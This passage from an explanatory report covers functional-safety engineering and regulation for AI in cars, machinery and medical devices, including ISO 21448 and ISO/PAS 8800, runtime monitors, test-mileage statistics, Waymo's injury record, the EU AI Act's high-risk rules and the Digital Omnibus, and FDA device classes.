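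Evidence for much larger increases is hard to check. Participants from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that fixing a mistake after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it earlier on large projects, but they didn't supply the underlying data. Menzies and colleagues examined nine sources that other researchers had cited as studies of the effect. Only one used data from real projects, and several were fictitious examples. On a safety-critical missile defence system with a million lines of code, design changes took only about twice as much effort as changes to the code and tests.

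So a company can't count on saving much programming time by starting early. But when a mistake can injure someone, the injury matters much more than the programming time. Adding the 24-hour rule may take the hospital only an hour, whether it finds the old kidney result during a final test or after a patient has bled to death. The hospital needs to find the problem before the system is used for the first patient, and a team that tests well could do that even if it missed the problem during planning.

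Some design choices are much harder to reverse than a line of code. Menzies and colleagues accept that early mistakes in a system's basic architecture, such as that of an aircraft carrier, may still be too expensive to correct. For an AI system, these choices include where the sensors go, whether a separate device can apply the brakes, and which people appear in the training data. A software update can't add the low sensor a hospital robot needs to detect a patient on the floor. A company with limited time should settle these choices first, starting with those that could kill someone. It can leave the wording of the warning screen until doctors have tried it.

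## Can methods built for conventional systems handle machine learning?

Engineers developed integrity levels, code analysis and most kinds of hazard analysis for switches, relays and programs that people write line by line. These methods still work for much of an AI product. A warehouse truck's brakes wear out the same way whether a person or a neural network controls them, and a crushed foot is equally severe. The methods are harder to apply to the trained model, whose behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples.

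### What the older methods assume

Conventional software safety assumes that engineers can specify everything the system should do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and find the fault behind any failure.

Engineers can write a complete specification for the reactor's shutdown system, which cuts the power above a set temperature, but not for the truck's person detector. A person may be crouching, carrying a box that hides their face or lying under a tarpaulin, and engineers train a model because they can't describe all these cases in rules. The training images in effect become the specification, and nobody has a list of the cases they leave out.

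Traceability is also a problem for machine learning. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain an assessor follows from a requirement to its implementation, its verification, the resulting evidence and a clause of the standard. This chain breaks for a trained detector, because no identifiable part of it implements a requirement such as "detect people in wheelchairs". Reading the code doesn't help much, because it mostly multiplies and adds, in the same order for every image. Processing a single photograph can run nearly every line, so one test could achieve almost full code coverage.

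Nagy and Sivapragasam point out that testing every possible input takes so much computing time that it is almost impossible even for small systems. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10^24,082 possible versions.

Faults are also harder to isolate. A programmer whose mistake makes the truck ignore sensor faults can correct one line and show that the rest of the program hasn't changed. If the detector misses people in wheelchairs, engineers add pictures of wheelchairs and retrain it, which can change numbers throughout the model. The new version may detect wheelchairs but miss people pushing trolleys, so engineers have to repeat the earlier tests. Andreasyan and colleagues count this repeated validation among the recurring costs of cars that receive software updates.

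### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, in which something fails to work as its designers intended. A separate standard, ISO 21448, deals with systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation, and with foreseeable misuse. Engineers call its subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. For a car's pedestrian detector, the division looks like this:

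| What happens | Standard |
|---|---|
| A loose cable cuts off the camera | ISO 26262 |
| A coding mistake discards every image taken while the car is turning | ISO 26262 |
| The camera and software work normally, but low sun hides a pedestrian | ISO 21448 |
| The specification never mentioned people lying in the road | ISO 21448 |
| A driver reads a book because the car seems to manage alone | ISO 21448 |

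Uber's fatal crash in Tempe mostly belongs in the last three rows, because the software worked as its designers had built it.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then improve the system or restrict its use. They classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. They can test the known unsafe scenarios directly, but they have to search for the unknown unsafe ones by driving, simulation and analysis until they have reason to believe that few remain. Showing that few remain is much harder than showing that a system has no faults such as a loose cable.

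A function can need this work even if it has no integrity level under ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hands-off driving, in which the car steers while the driver watches the road. The system should activate only on divided highways with clear lane markings, and perception software checks those conditions. If the software mistakes an unsuitable road for a suitable one, the driver may let go of the wheel on a road that requires manual steering.

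Because the driver remained responsible, the researchers rated the unintended activation as QM, meaning ordinary quality procedures were enough. But the activation could cause a severe injury that some drivers would fail to prevent, so ISO 21448 required a separate assessment of the residual risk. The researchers traced the possible cause to a hidden problem in what the model had learned, and proposed using different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car was on a permitted road. The paper assumes the residual risk was too high and has no data on how often the mistake would happen. Even so, the example is a good reason not to treat a QM rating as proof that a learned component can't hurt anyone.

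### Sorting AI by its role

Outside the car industry, the main guide is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on functional safety and AI. It sorts an AI component in two ways. The first is by usage level, which describes the component's role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety-related system while it operates | A person detector that triggers the truck's emergency stop |
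| B | Used only to develop such a system | A tool that helps to write the emergency-stop software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The reactor's heater controller, whose mistakes determine how often the shutdown system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept separate, so that it can't affect it | A program that predicts when the factory will need more packaging |

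Levels A and B each have two subdivisions, depending on whether the AI can make decisions automatically.

The report also sorts the technology into three classes by how far engineers can apply existing safety standards to it. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review under those standards, which might include a decision tree short enough to read in full. In class II, the standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. In class III, no suitable set of methods is known. A deep network that detects people could be class II in a well-lit aisle and class III on a public road at night, depending on the evidence its makers can produce.

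The two gradings are useful together because a company can solve a problem either by using a simpler technology or by moving the AI to a less critical role. For example, adding an independent shutdown system puts the reactor's heater controller in level C, where its mistakes matter less. Neither grading accounts for severity, so a company still needs an integrity level to decide how much evidence is enough. The boundary between classes II and III is also a matter of judgement, and a company with a product to sell will tend to conclude that its methods are sufficient.

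A technical report can only give information and guidance. ISO and IEC have drafted a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can also contain requirements for an assessor to check. The draft has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples.

### The AI life cycle for road vehicles

Carmakers have a more detailed document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 adds a life cycle for AI to the existing vehicle standards, including checks on training data and monitoring after release. Another specification, ISO/TS 5083, brings the vehicle standards together for automated driving.

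*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. A conventional program can do this by measuring the current that flows in and out, but the battery's behaviour also changes with temperature and age, and a trained model can learn these effects. If the model estimates the charge at 60% when it is actually 90%, the car may overcharge the battery. The battery could then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment, which is the most severe hazard in the case study.

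The work begins with a division of labour. ISO 26262 continues to apply to the vehicle function as a whole and to its conventional parts, such as a hand-written program that prepares the sensor readings. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and the trained model inside it. The life cycle then runs roughly as follows, with illustrative details for the battery:

| Step | Battery example |
|---|---|
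| Pass a safety requirement down from the vehicle to the AI system | The model must not underestimate the charge by more than a set margin |
| Choose and check the data | Include hot, cold and old batteries |
| Train and test the model | Measure its errors with normal, noisy and faulty readings |
| Revise the wider design if the model can't meet the requirement | Use the conventional estimate in freezing weather |
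| Monitor the car in service | Check whether ageing batteries still resemble the training data |

The fourth row differs most from ordinary software development, where a team working from a sound specification expects to meet it eventually. A team training a model may find that it can't get suitable data, or that the model performs poorly in new conditions, and the vehicle's designers then have to lower their requirements for the model.

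The researchers tested the model, a recurrent neural network, by corrupting its inputs. This type of network processes readings in sequence, and the model made each estimate from 300 steps of voltage, current and temperature data. A computer stores each reading as 64 binary digits. The researchers fixed one digit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle, as a hardware fault might, and compared the new estimates with the originals. They repeated this for 62 of the 64 digits of each input.

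Voltage faults caused the largest errors and temperature faults the smallest. This was hard to predict from the data, because fixing digits at 0 distorted the temperature readings most. The network's output evidently depended less on temperature, though nobody had programmed it that way.

The effect also depended on the battery's charge. With the 11th digit of the voltage fixed at 1, the estimates went badly wrong only below about 44% charge. The program scales every reading to between 0 and 1, and in readings above 0.5 this digit is already 1. A reading of 0.8 stays the same, while a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6. An engineer who tested this fault only on a full battery would conclude that it was harmless. A simple range check would catch it, since no correct reading can exceed 1.

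The study shows how to apply the process but falls well short of showing that the battery is safe. The training data came from six discharge cycles, although the worst hazard arises during charging. The researchers used a model that performed well at room temperature, and they left testing the battery's main safeguard, a monitor, for later work.

### A simple monitor for a complex model

In the battery design, a conventional program monitors the voltage and temperature and can block the model's estimate to prevent dangerous overheating. In this common arrangement, a complex component performs well most of the time, and a simpler one intervenes when the complex component's output leaves a safe range. Engineers can verify the simpler component with conventional methods, so they can assign most of the safety requirement to it.

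According to Skoglund and colleagues, this works only if the monitor can intervene for every way the complex component can fail. Otherwise the complex component must still meet part of the safety requirement, and the engineers must still verify a neural network.

The condition is easiest to meet when a sensor can measure the danger directly. A laser scanner that stops the truck when anything comes within two metres doesn't need to recognise people. It will also stop for a cardboard box, which is inconvenient but safe. A car at motorway speed can't stop for every plastic bag, so its monitor has to distinguish a bag from a child, which is the task the neural network was needed for.

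Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor required the detector to be more than 80% confident about any object it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres, in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke its safety requirement 31 times without warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 images in a row, and the monitor flagged the disappearance because it had been tracking that pedestrian.

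In both of the failures the monitor missed, the detector had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The monitor had no rule against this. Yang and Wang propose adding one against classifying a real pedestrian as a statue. That works in a simulator, which has a record of what every object really is. On a road, the monitor would need another way to recognise the pedestrian, such as a thermal camera, which would have its own blind spots.

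Uber's software never classified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian, so a rule about objects "classified as a pedestrian" would not have applied to her. A rule about any object moving towards the car's path might have applied.

A monitor can also fail because it relies on the same data as the model. If the battery's voltage sensor freezes at a normal-looking value, both the model and the monitor may accept it. Adding a separate voltage sensor would help more than making the monitor more sophisticated.

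Yang and Wang suggest that a monitor developed to automotive level B could support an AI function that needs level D, the highest. When a level D requirement is split between two parts, their levels have to add up to D. A level B monitor therefore leaves a level B requirement on the neural network, and only a level D monitor would leave the network with no requirement.

False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. This one raised none in 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, a car that met 50 such scenarios a day would make almost two needless emergency stops daily. The detection rate is also uncertain. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 99%.

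### How much testing would be enough?

When engineers can't verify a model by reading it, they can run it for a long time and count the failures. Suppose it runs for n hours without one. If its true failure rate is r per hour, the probability of such a clean record is:

e^(−r × n)

The highest plausible rate is the one at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Solving for r gives the 95% upper bound:

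r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After a model runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, engineers can conclude only that it probably fails less than once in 333 hours. To support the claim that it fails less than once in 100 million hours, the usual target for hardware faults at automotive level D, they need about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate those hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 470 million hours.

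Even this assumes that the software never changes and the test roads resemble the roads customers will use. An update can introduce new failures, so hours from an older version count only if engineers can argue that the versions behave alike. Chen and colleagues add that the range of driving situations is too large for any test programme to cover completely.

Engineers need less testing if they use two detectors and test each separately. Showing that one detector misses at most one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If two such detectors' misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person at most once in 100 million encounters, which would take 300 million encounters to show directly. But this works only if the misses are unrelated, and 30,000 encounters are too few to establish that to the accuracy needed. Simulation can supply more encounters, provided someone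 has shown that the simulated sensors fail where the real ones do.

Testing can show that a system is bad much more easily than it can show that one is very good. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and the tests revealed several previously unknown dangerous situations. At that rate, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 1,000 miles without a crash.

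In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied these statistics to driverless cars in RAND's *Driving to Safety*. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, the cars would have to travel:

3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, because small differences are hard to tell from chance.

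Test driving can show whether a company's cars injure fewer people long before it can show whether they kill fewer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles in the report, so the first calculation gives only about 4 million miles for them. Many people took the report to mean that test driving could never settle whether the cars were safer before they went on sale, which was a fair reading only for deaths.

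### The record on injuries

The largest set of results comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by June 2026. Its human benchmark uses police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Its researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, and raise the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

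The table compares crashes involving Waymo's cars, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are derived from Waymo's published figures. The 95% confidence intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
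|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

These reductions are large, and chance can't explain them. The remaining doubts concern how Waymo made the comparison. The correction for unreported crashes makes a modest difference. Without it, the human figure for injury crashes would be about 700, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury result is more sensitive to the method because it is based on three crashes. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks cases without one as unknown. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the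 reduction would be 90%.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the company's data, but Waymo is still judging its own product. The best check by outsiders is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which found the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS announced in July. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 that people would normally report to the police, whatever their severity.

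The researchers read the companies' own accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They excluded about four-fifths, including some in which a person complained of pain but left the scene. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles of driverless Waymo travel. Smart Cities Dive reports resulting rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The 95% interval for that reduction, calculated as in the table, is about 60% to 76%. Even if the researchers had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower.

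The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though on little data. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. This doesn't contradict the 35% figure, because the two cover different years and kinds of crash, but anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which crashes it covers.

The reduction in crashes also varies by crash type. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This is plausible, since software can control the car's following distance but not the driver behind.

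### Criticism of the injury studies

Both studies depend on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. US companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. A modest error in Waymo's mileage would change the results little. The 82% reduction in injury crashes would disappear only if the cars had driven less than a fifth of the stated distance.

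*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types between automated and human-driven cars. For example, if intersection crashes make up a smaller share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, Waymo's cars have probably become better at intersections in particular. The results agree with Waymo's, but this comparison can't show whether crashes are rarer overall.

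The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two other limits of the IIHS study. Freeways, which are missing from Waymo's record in the study, account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. That is a good answer to the concern about empty cars. The large reduction in injuries to pedestrians, who are outside the car, is also a good answer to that concern, but neither addresses the lack of freeway driving.

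Newer cars have better safety equipment, which might account for part of the benefit. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age seems to explain little of the difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equipment such as automatic braking, and Waymo collaborated on the study.

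None of these results applies to driverless cars in general. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the vehicles they studied, and the test of Autoware.Universe shows how much worse another system can be. The injury record also gives little information about why Waymo's software works or what it will do in a situation it hasn't encountered, so it can't replace the hazard analysis. IIHS considers current data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, because its researchers had to read and classify hundreds of crash reports by hand.

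### Can the record show fewer deaths?

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and does not report them separately. The arithmetic supports this. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, the 95% upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is the human rate. With one death, it would be about 1.7. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its count would include a speeding driver who died after hitting a stopped Waymo car.

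A 95% reduction in crashes causing "serious injury or worse" does not show that deaths fell by 95%. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes, most of them causing serious injuries rather than deaths. A system could prevent nearly all the serious-injury crashes and still be poor at avoiding the rarer fatal ones.

A large improvement would take far less driving to detect than the 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. If Waymo's cars have 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have one or two deaths in about 640 million miles, compared with seven for human drivers. Two or fewer deaths would show a lower rate with 95% confidence, and there would be about an 83% chance of that result. This estimate uses the national death rate, which is only a rough guide to city streets, so the distance needed could be quite different. Freeway driving would need a separate count,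 because a car that is safe at 25 miles per hour may not be safe at 65.

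## How do laws tie safety duties to the risk of injury?

Before a product has an injury record, legislators usually have to decide how much safety work it needs, so they sort products into categories and attach duties to each one. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers nearly every industry, attaches a long list of duties to its "high-risk" category. The United States has no equivalent law for AI in general, but the FDA has regulated medical devices by risk class since 1976 and uses the same classes for devices that contain AI.

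### Two routes to high-risk status

One way an AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act is by being a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside organisation checks the product before it goes on sale. The organisation is usually a notified body, often a private testing company that a government has authorised.

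A system can be a safety component because its maker intends it to prevent or reduce a danger, or because its failure would endanger someone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of both. A vision system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area qualifies because it is meant to protect people. A program that times a lift's doors may be meant only to move people efficiently, but it qualifies because a malfunction could injure someone. A smart thermostat that learns a household's routine does not qualify if the worst result of a failure is a cold room.

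Under the draft, the failure must be more than "a theoretical possibility", a condition that NIST doesn't set. The Commission doesn't give a numerical threshold for how likely the failure must be.

The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. Most of them, such as recruitment and credit scoring, threaten people's rights more than their health. A few could lead directly to injury, including safety components in road traffic control or the supply of water, gas and electricity, and software that ranks emergency patients. For these uses, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) carries out the conformity assessment itself.

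Both routes lead to the same category, so an AI system that keeps a toy from pinching a child's finger can have the same legal status as one that shuts down a leaking gas system. Any difference in how strictly the two are treated has to come from the safety law for each product and from how the provider manages the risks.

### Risk management under Article 9

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. For a program that ranks patients in an emergency department, the provider would first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It would then estimate those risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, such as a nurse using the program on children when it was designed for adults. Once hospitals were using the program, the provider would add any risks that appeared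 in the monitoring data.

The measures follow the order engineers already use. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design "as far as technically feasible", then adds safeguards against the risks that remain, and finally gives users information and training. Before sale, it must test the program against metrics and probability thresholds it set in advance. It must also consider whether the program could harm children or other vulnerable people.

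Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from all of them together, be "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't set a limit, so the provider makes that judgement. Its design requirement is stricter than Britain's "reasonably practicable" test in one respect, because it doesn't mention cost. A provider could still argue that an expensive second sensor is unnecessary once the residual risk is acceptable.

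Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had been published and that the rest were still in development.

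### The new dates

These delays were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and sets these dates:

| AI system | Example | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Listed use | Ranking emergency patients | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Part of a regulated product | Medical scans, lifts, toys, gas appliances | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
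| Part of a machine | The warehouse truck's person detector | Through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Part of a car or aircraft | A driverless car's pedestrian detector | Through vehicle or aviation law, as the EU updates it |

Article 9 therefore doesn't apply directly to driverless cars.

Systems already on sale get further relief. If a company sells one lift with a particular AI door controller before August 2028, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies from redesigning products that may already be safe. It also gives them a reason to launch just before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even if those changes would prevent injuries.

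### Machinery that learns

The Omnibus removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027 (*Webinar*, from the Swedish research institute RISE).

The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to assess all safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, as well as any such system built into a machine. Manufacturers can assess some other dangerous equipment themselves, including ordinary devices that detect people, if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Most remaining machines need no outside assessment.

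The strict rule clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning from images in the customer's warehouse. It is less clear whether the rule covers a detector that learned only at the factory and never changes after sale. A fixed detector is easier to test because the assessor examines the same version that runs in the warehouse, but it can still miss a worker. If it counts as an ordinary detector, its maker could avoid an outside assessment once suitable standards exist.

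Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a worker and leaves no record of why. They argue that machinery is no longer subject to clear legal duties on matters such as data quality and cybersecurity, and that the replacement rules may not arrive until August 2028.

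Part of this criticism is too strong. The AI Act's duties for other products also start in August 2028, so the move to machinery law creates no extra gap if the Commission acts on time. The Machinery Regulation also requires makers of self-evolving control systems to make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions, although it lets authorities, rather than the driver, request the data.

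The concern about lateness is more convincing. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can take up to four months to object to the new rules, so the Commission should adopt them by early April 2028. The Commission has already missed two deadlines for its classification guidelines under the Act, according to CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*. If it is late again, a lift's AI could face the full requirements while a forklift's does not.

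### How the FDA scales evidence

The FDA puts medical devices in three classes, according to their intended use and how much control is needed to make them reasonably safe and effective.

| Class | Risk | Usual requirement before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Basic controls, usually without an FDA review |
| II | Moderate | A "510(k)" submission showing that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market |
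| III | High | Premarket approval, normally with clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective |

A new type of device with no similar predecessor can enter class I or II through a separate review called De Novo. In 2018 the FDA used this route for IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. In the company's test of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease. The FDA put the program in class II, so software that works without a specialist isn't automatically placed in the highest class.

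The FDA's main guidance on evidence for AI devices is a draft from January 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA releases draft guidance on AI enabled medical devices*, the draft recommends that companies submit a device description, a risk management plan and evidence of performance, and that they plan for monitoring after sale. It also covers bias and clear labelling. The FDA has placed the final version on its "B-list", the lower-priority part of its publication plan.

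A company normally needs a new FDA submission for a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how to get changes approved in advance. The company describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

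Suppose a program for finding lung tumours needs retraining for a new scanner. The plan might allow this if the new version finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. If it finds 276 out of 300, or 92%, the 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 95%, so its true rate could still be below 90%. The company would need to test it on roughly 800 tumours, and again find 92% of them, to rule that out.

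Each update also has to be compared with a fixed standard. If each were allowed to be one percentage point worse than the previous version, ten updates could reduce the detection rate from 92% to 82%. A permanent minimum of 90% would prevent this.

### One product under both systems

In the US, a program that marks suspected tumours on chest X-rays while a radiologist still reads every image would normally be in class II. The FDA moved this type of image-analysis software down from class III in 2020, after concluding that specific controls, such as performance tests and labelling, were enough.

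In the EU, the class of diagnostic software depends on how badly a wrong decision could harm the patient. The software is in class IIa by default, IIb if the decision could cause a serious decline in health, and III if it could cause death or irreversible decline. Software that could miss a lung tumour would probably be in IIb or III, although the radiologist's independent reading may support the lower of the two. All three classes require assessment by a notified body, so the software is also high-risk under the AI Act.

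| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks it before sale | The FDA | A notified body |
| Main evidence | Performance comparable to a similar program, plus the controls for that type of device | A clinical evaluation, plus the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight from August 2028 |
| Risk management | Part of the company's quality system | Medical-device law and Article 9, which the company can combine in one process |
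| Planned changes | No new submission if they follow an authorised plan | The AI Act accepts changes defined in advance, but medical-device law may still require the notified body's approval |
| Report of a serious injury | Usually within 30 days | Within 15 days, or 10 if the patient dies |

A company could use much of the same testing in the EU and the US. The EU adds AI-specific duties, while US requirements depend more on the FDA's past decisions on similar devices. This makes US requirements easier to predict when a close predecessor exists, but a comparison with an old program is weak evidence if that program was never very good.

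The EU column may change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices out of the AI Act's direct requirements, much as the Omnibus has since done for machinery. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on combining Article 9 with existing risk management.

### Dangerous uses outside the categories

Critics argue that fixed categories miss some dangerous uses and burden some harmless ones. For example, EU law requires an outside assessment of household gas heaters, so an AI controller for one is high-risk if its failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. If the heater is electric and connects to Wi-Fi, the manufacturer can generally assess its electrical safety itself under the rules for radio equipment, so the controller may not be high-risk even if it could start a fatal fire.

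The medication program from the planning example, which recommends enoxaparin doses from patients' records, might fall into a similar gap in the US. Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device if it doesn't analyse images or certain medical signals and a health professional can independently review the basis for its advice. But a doctor who can review the basis for a dose could still approve one that relies on an outdated kidney result, as in that example. Because a wrong dose can kill, a notified body would probably have to assess the same program in the EU.

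The products are still regulated despite these gaps. The heater must meet general safety law, and the hospital is responsible for its patients. But the gaps leave out the additional work on data, testing and monitoring that might catch an AI failure before it hurts someone.

The law can also cover harmless systems. A maker may describe a program as a safety feature even though an independent mechanical device would prevent any injury if the program failed. That stated purpose is enough to make the program a safety component, so the maker could benefit from dropping the safety claim and selling the same program as a convenience. The Omnibus partly closes this loophole by treating AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the maker calls it. It excludes AI that is used solely for convenience or efficiency and has no bearing on safety.

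### When companies classify themselves

As with integrity levels, the company usually makes the first decision about its own product's status. Under the AI Act, it can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk of harm and performs, for example, only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A company might claim this exemption for a program that turns paramedics' notes into a standard form, but if the program leaves out "chest pain", a nurse could put the patient at the back of the queue.

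The company must document its reasons and register the exempt system in an EU database. National authorities can request the full assessment, and Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s draft guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* notes that they can penalise misclassification. But under the Omnibus, the database entry no longer includes the list of countries where the system is on sale or the short summary of why it isn't high-risk. Outsiders can still see which exemption the company used, but they can't judge its reasoning. A company that decides its lift software isn't a safety component doesn't have to register that decision.

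There is little direct evidence of how companies will classify systems under the AI Act, because the duties haven't started. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under drafts of the law. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and couldn't decide about the other 40%. Product safety and critical infrastructure were among the areas with the most unclear cases. The final Act and the Omnibus have since clarified some definitions, and the sample wasn't representative of all AI products, so the share of unclear cases today could be quite different.

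Laws can be hard to enforce when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but employers decide whether their own tools fall under the law. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had legitimately decided that it didn't apply. Hiring software rarely injures anyone, but an inspector would have the same difficulty with a medical or industrial product whose maker had privately decided that a safety law didn't cover it.

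### Why keep fixed categories?

Assessing each product's risk individually would instead require estimates of failure rates and exposure, which are hard to make and easy to adjust. A company that wants a lower grade could dispute a probability more easily than it could dispute that its product is a gas heater.

Categories also help companies plan. A manufacturer that knows before design begins that it will need an outside assessment can collect the right test data and reserve time with the assessor. If that requirement depended on a risk estimate made at the end, the manufacturer might learn too late that it needed another year of evidence. Unclear categories can cause the same surprise, which harms small companies most.

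Legislators and regulators can correct a category that proves wrong, as the FDA did for image-analysis software. The Commission can amend the EU's list of uses, and Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) describes a review of whether the list needs updating. Corrections take time, so authorities also need the power to act on a dangerous product in a low category.

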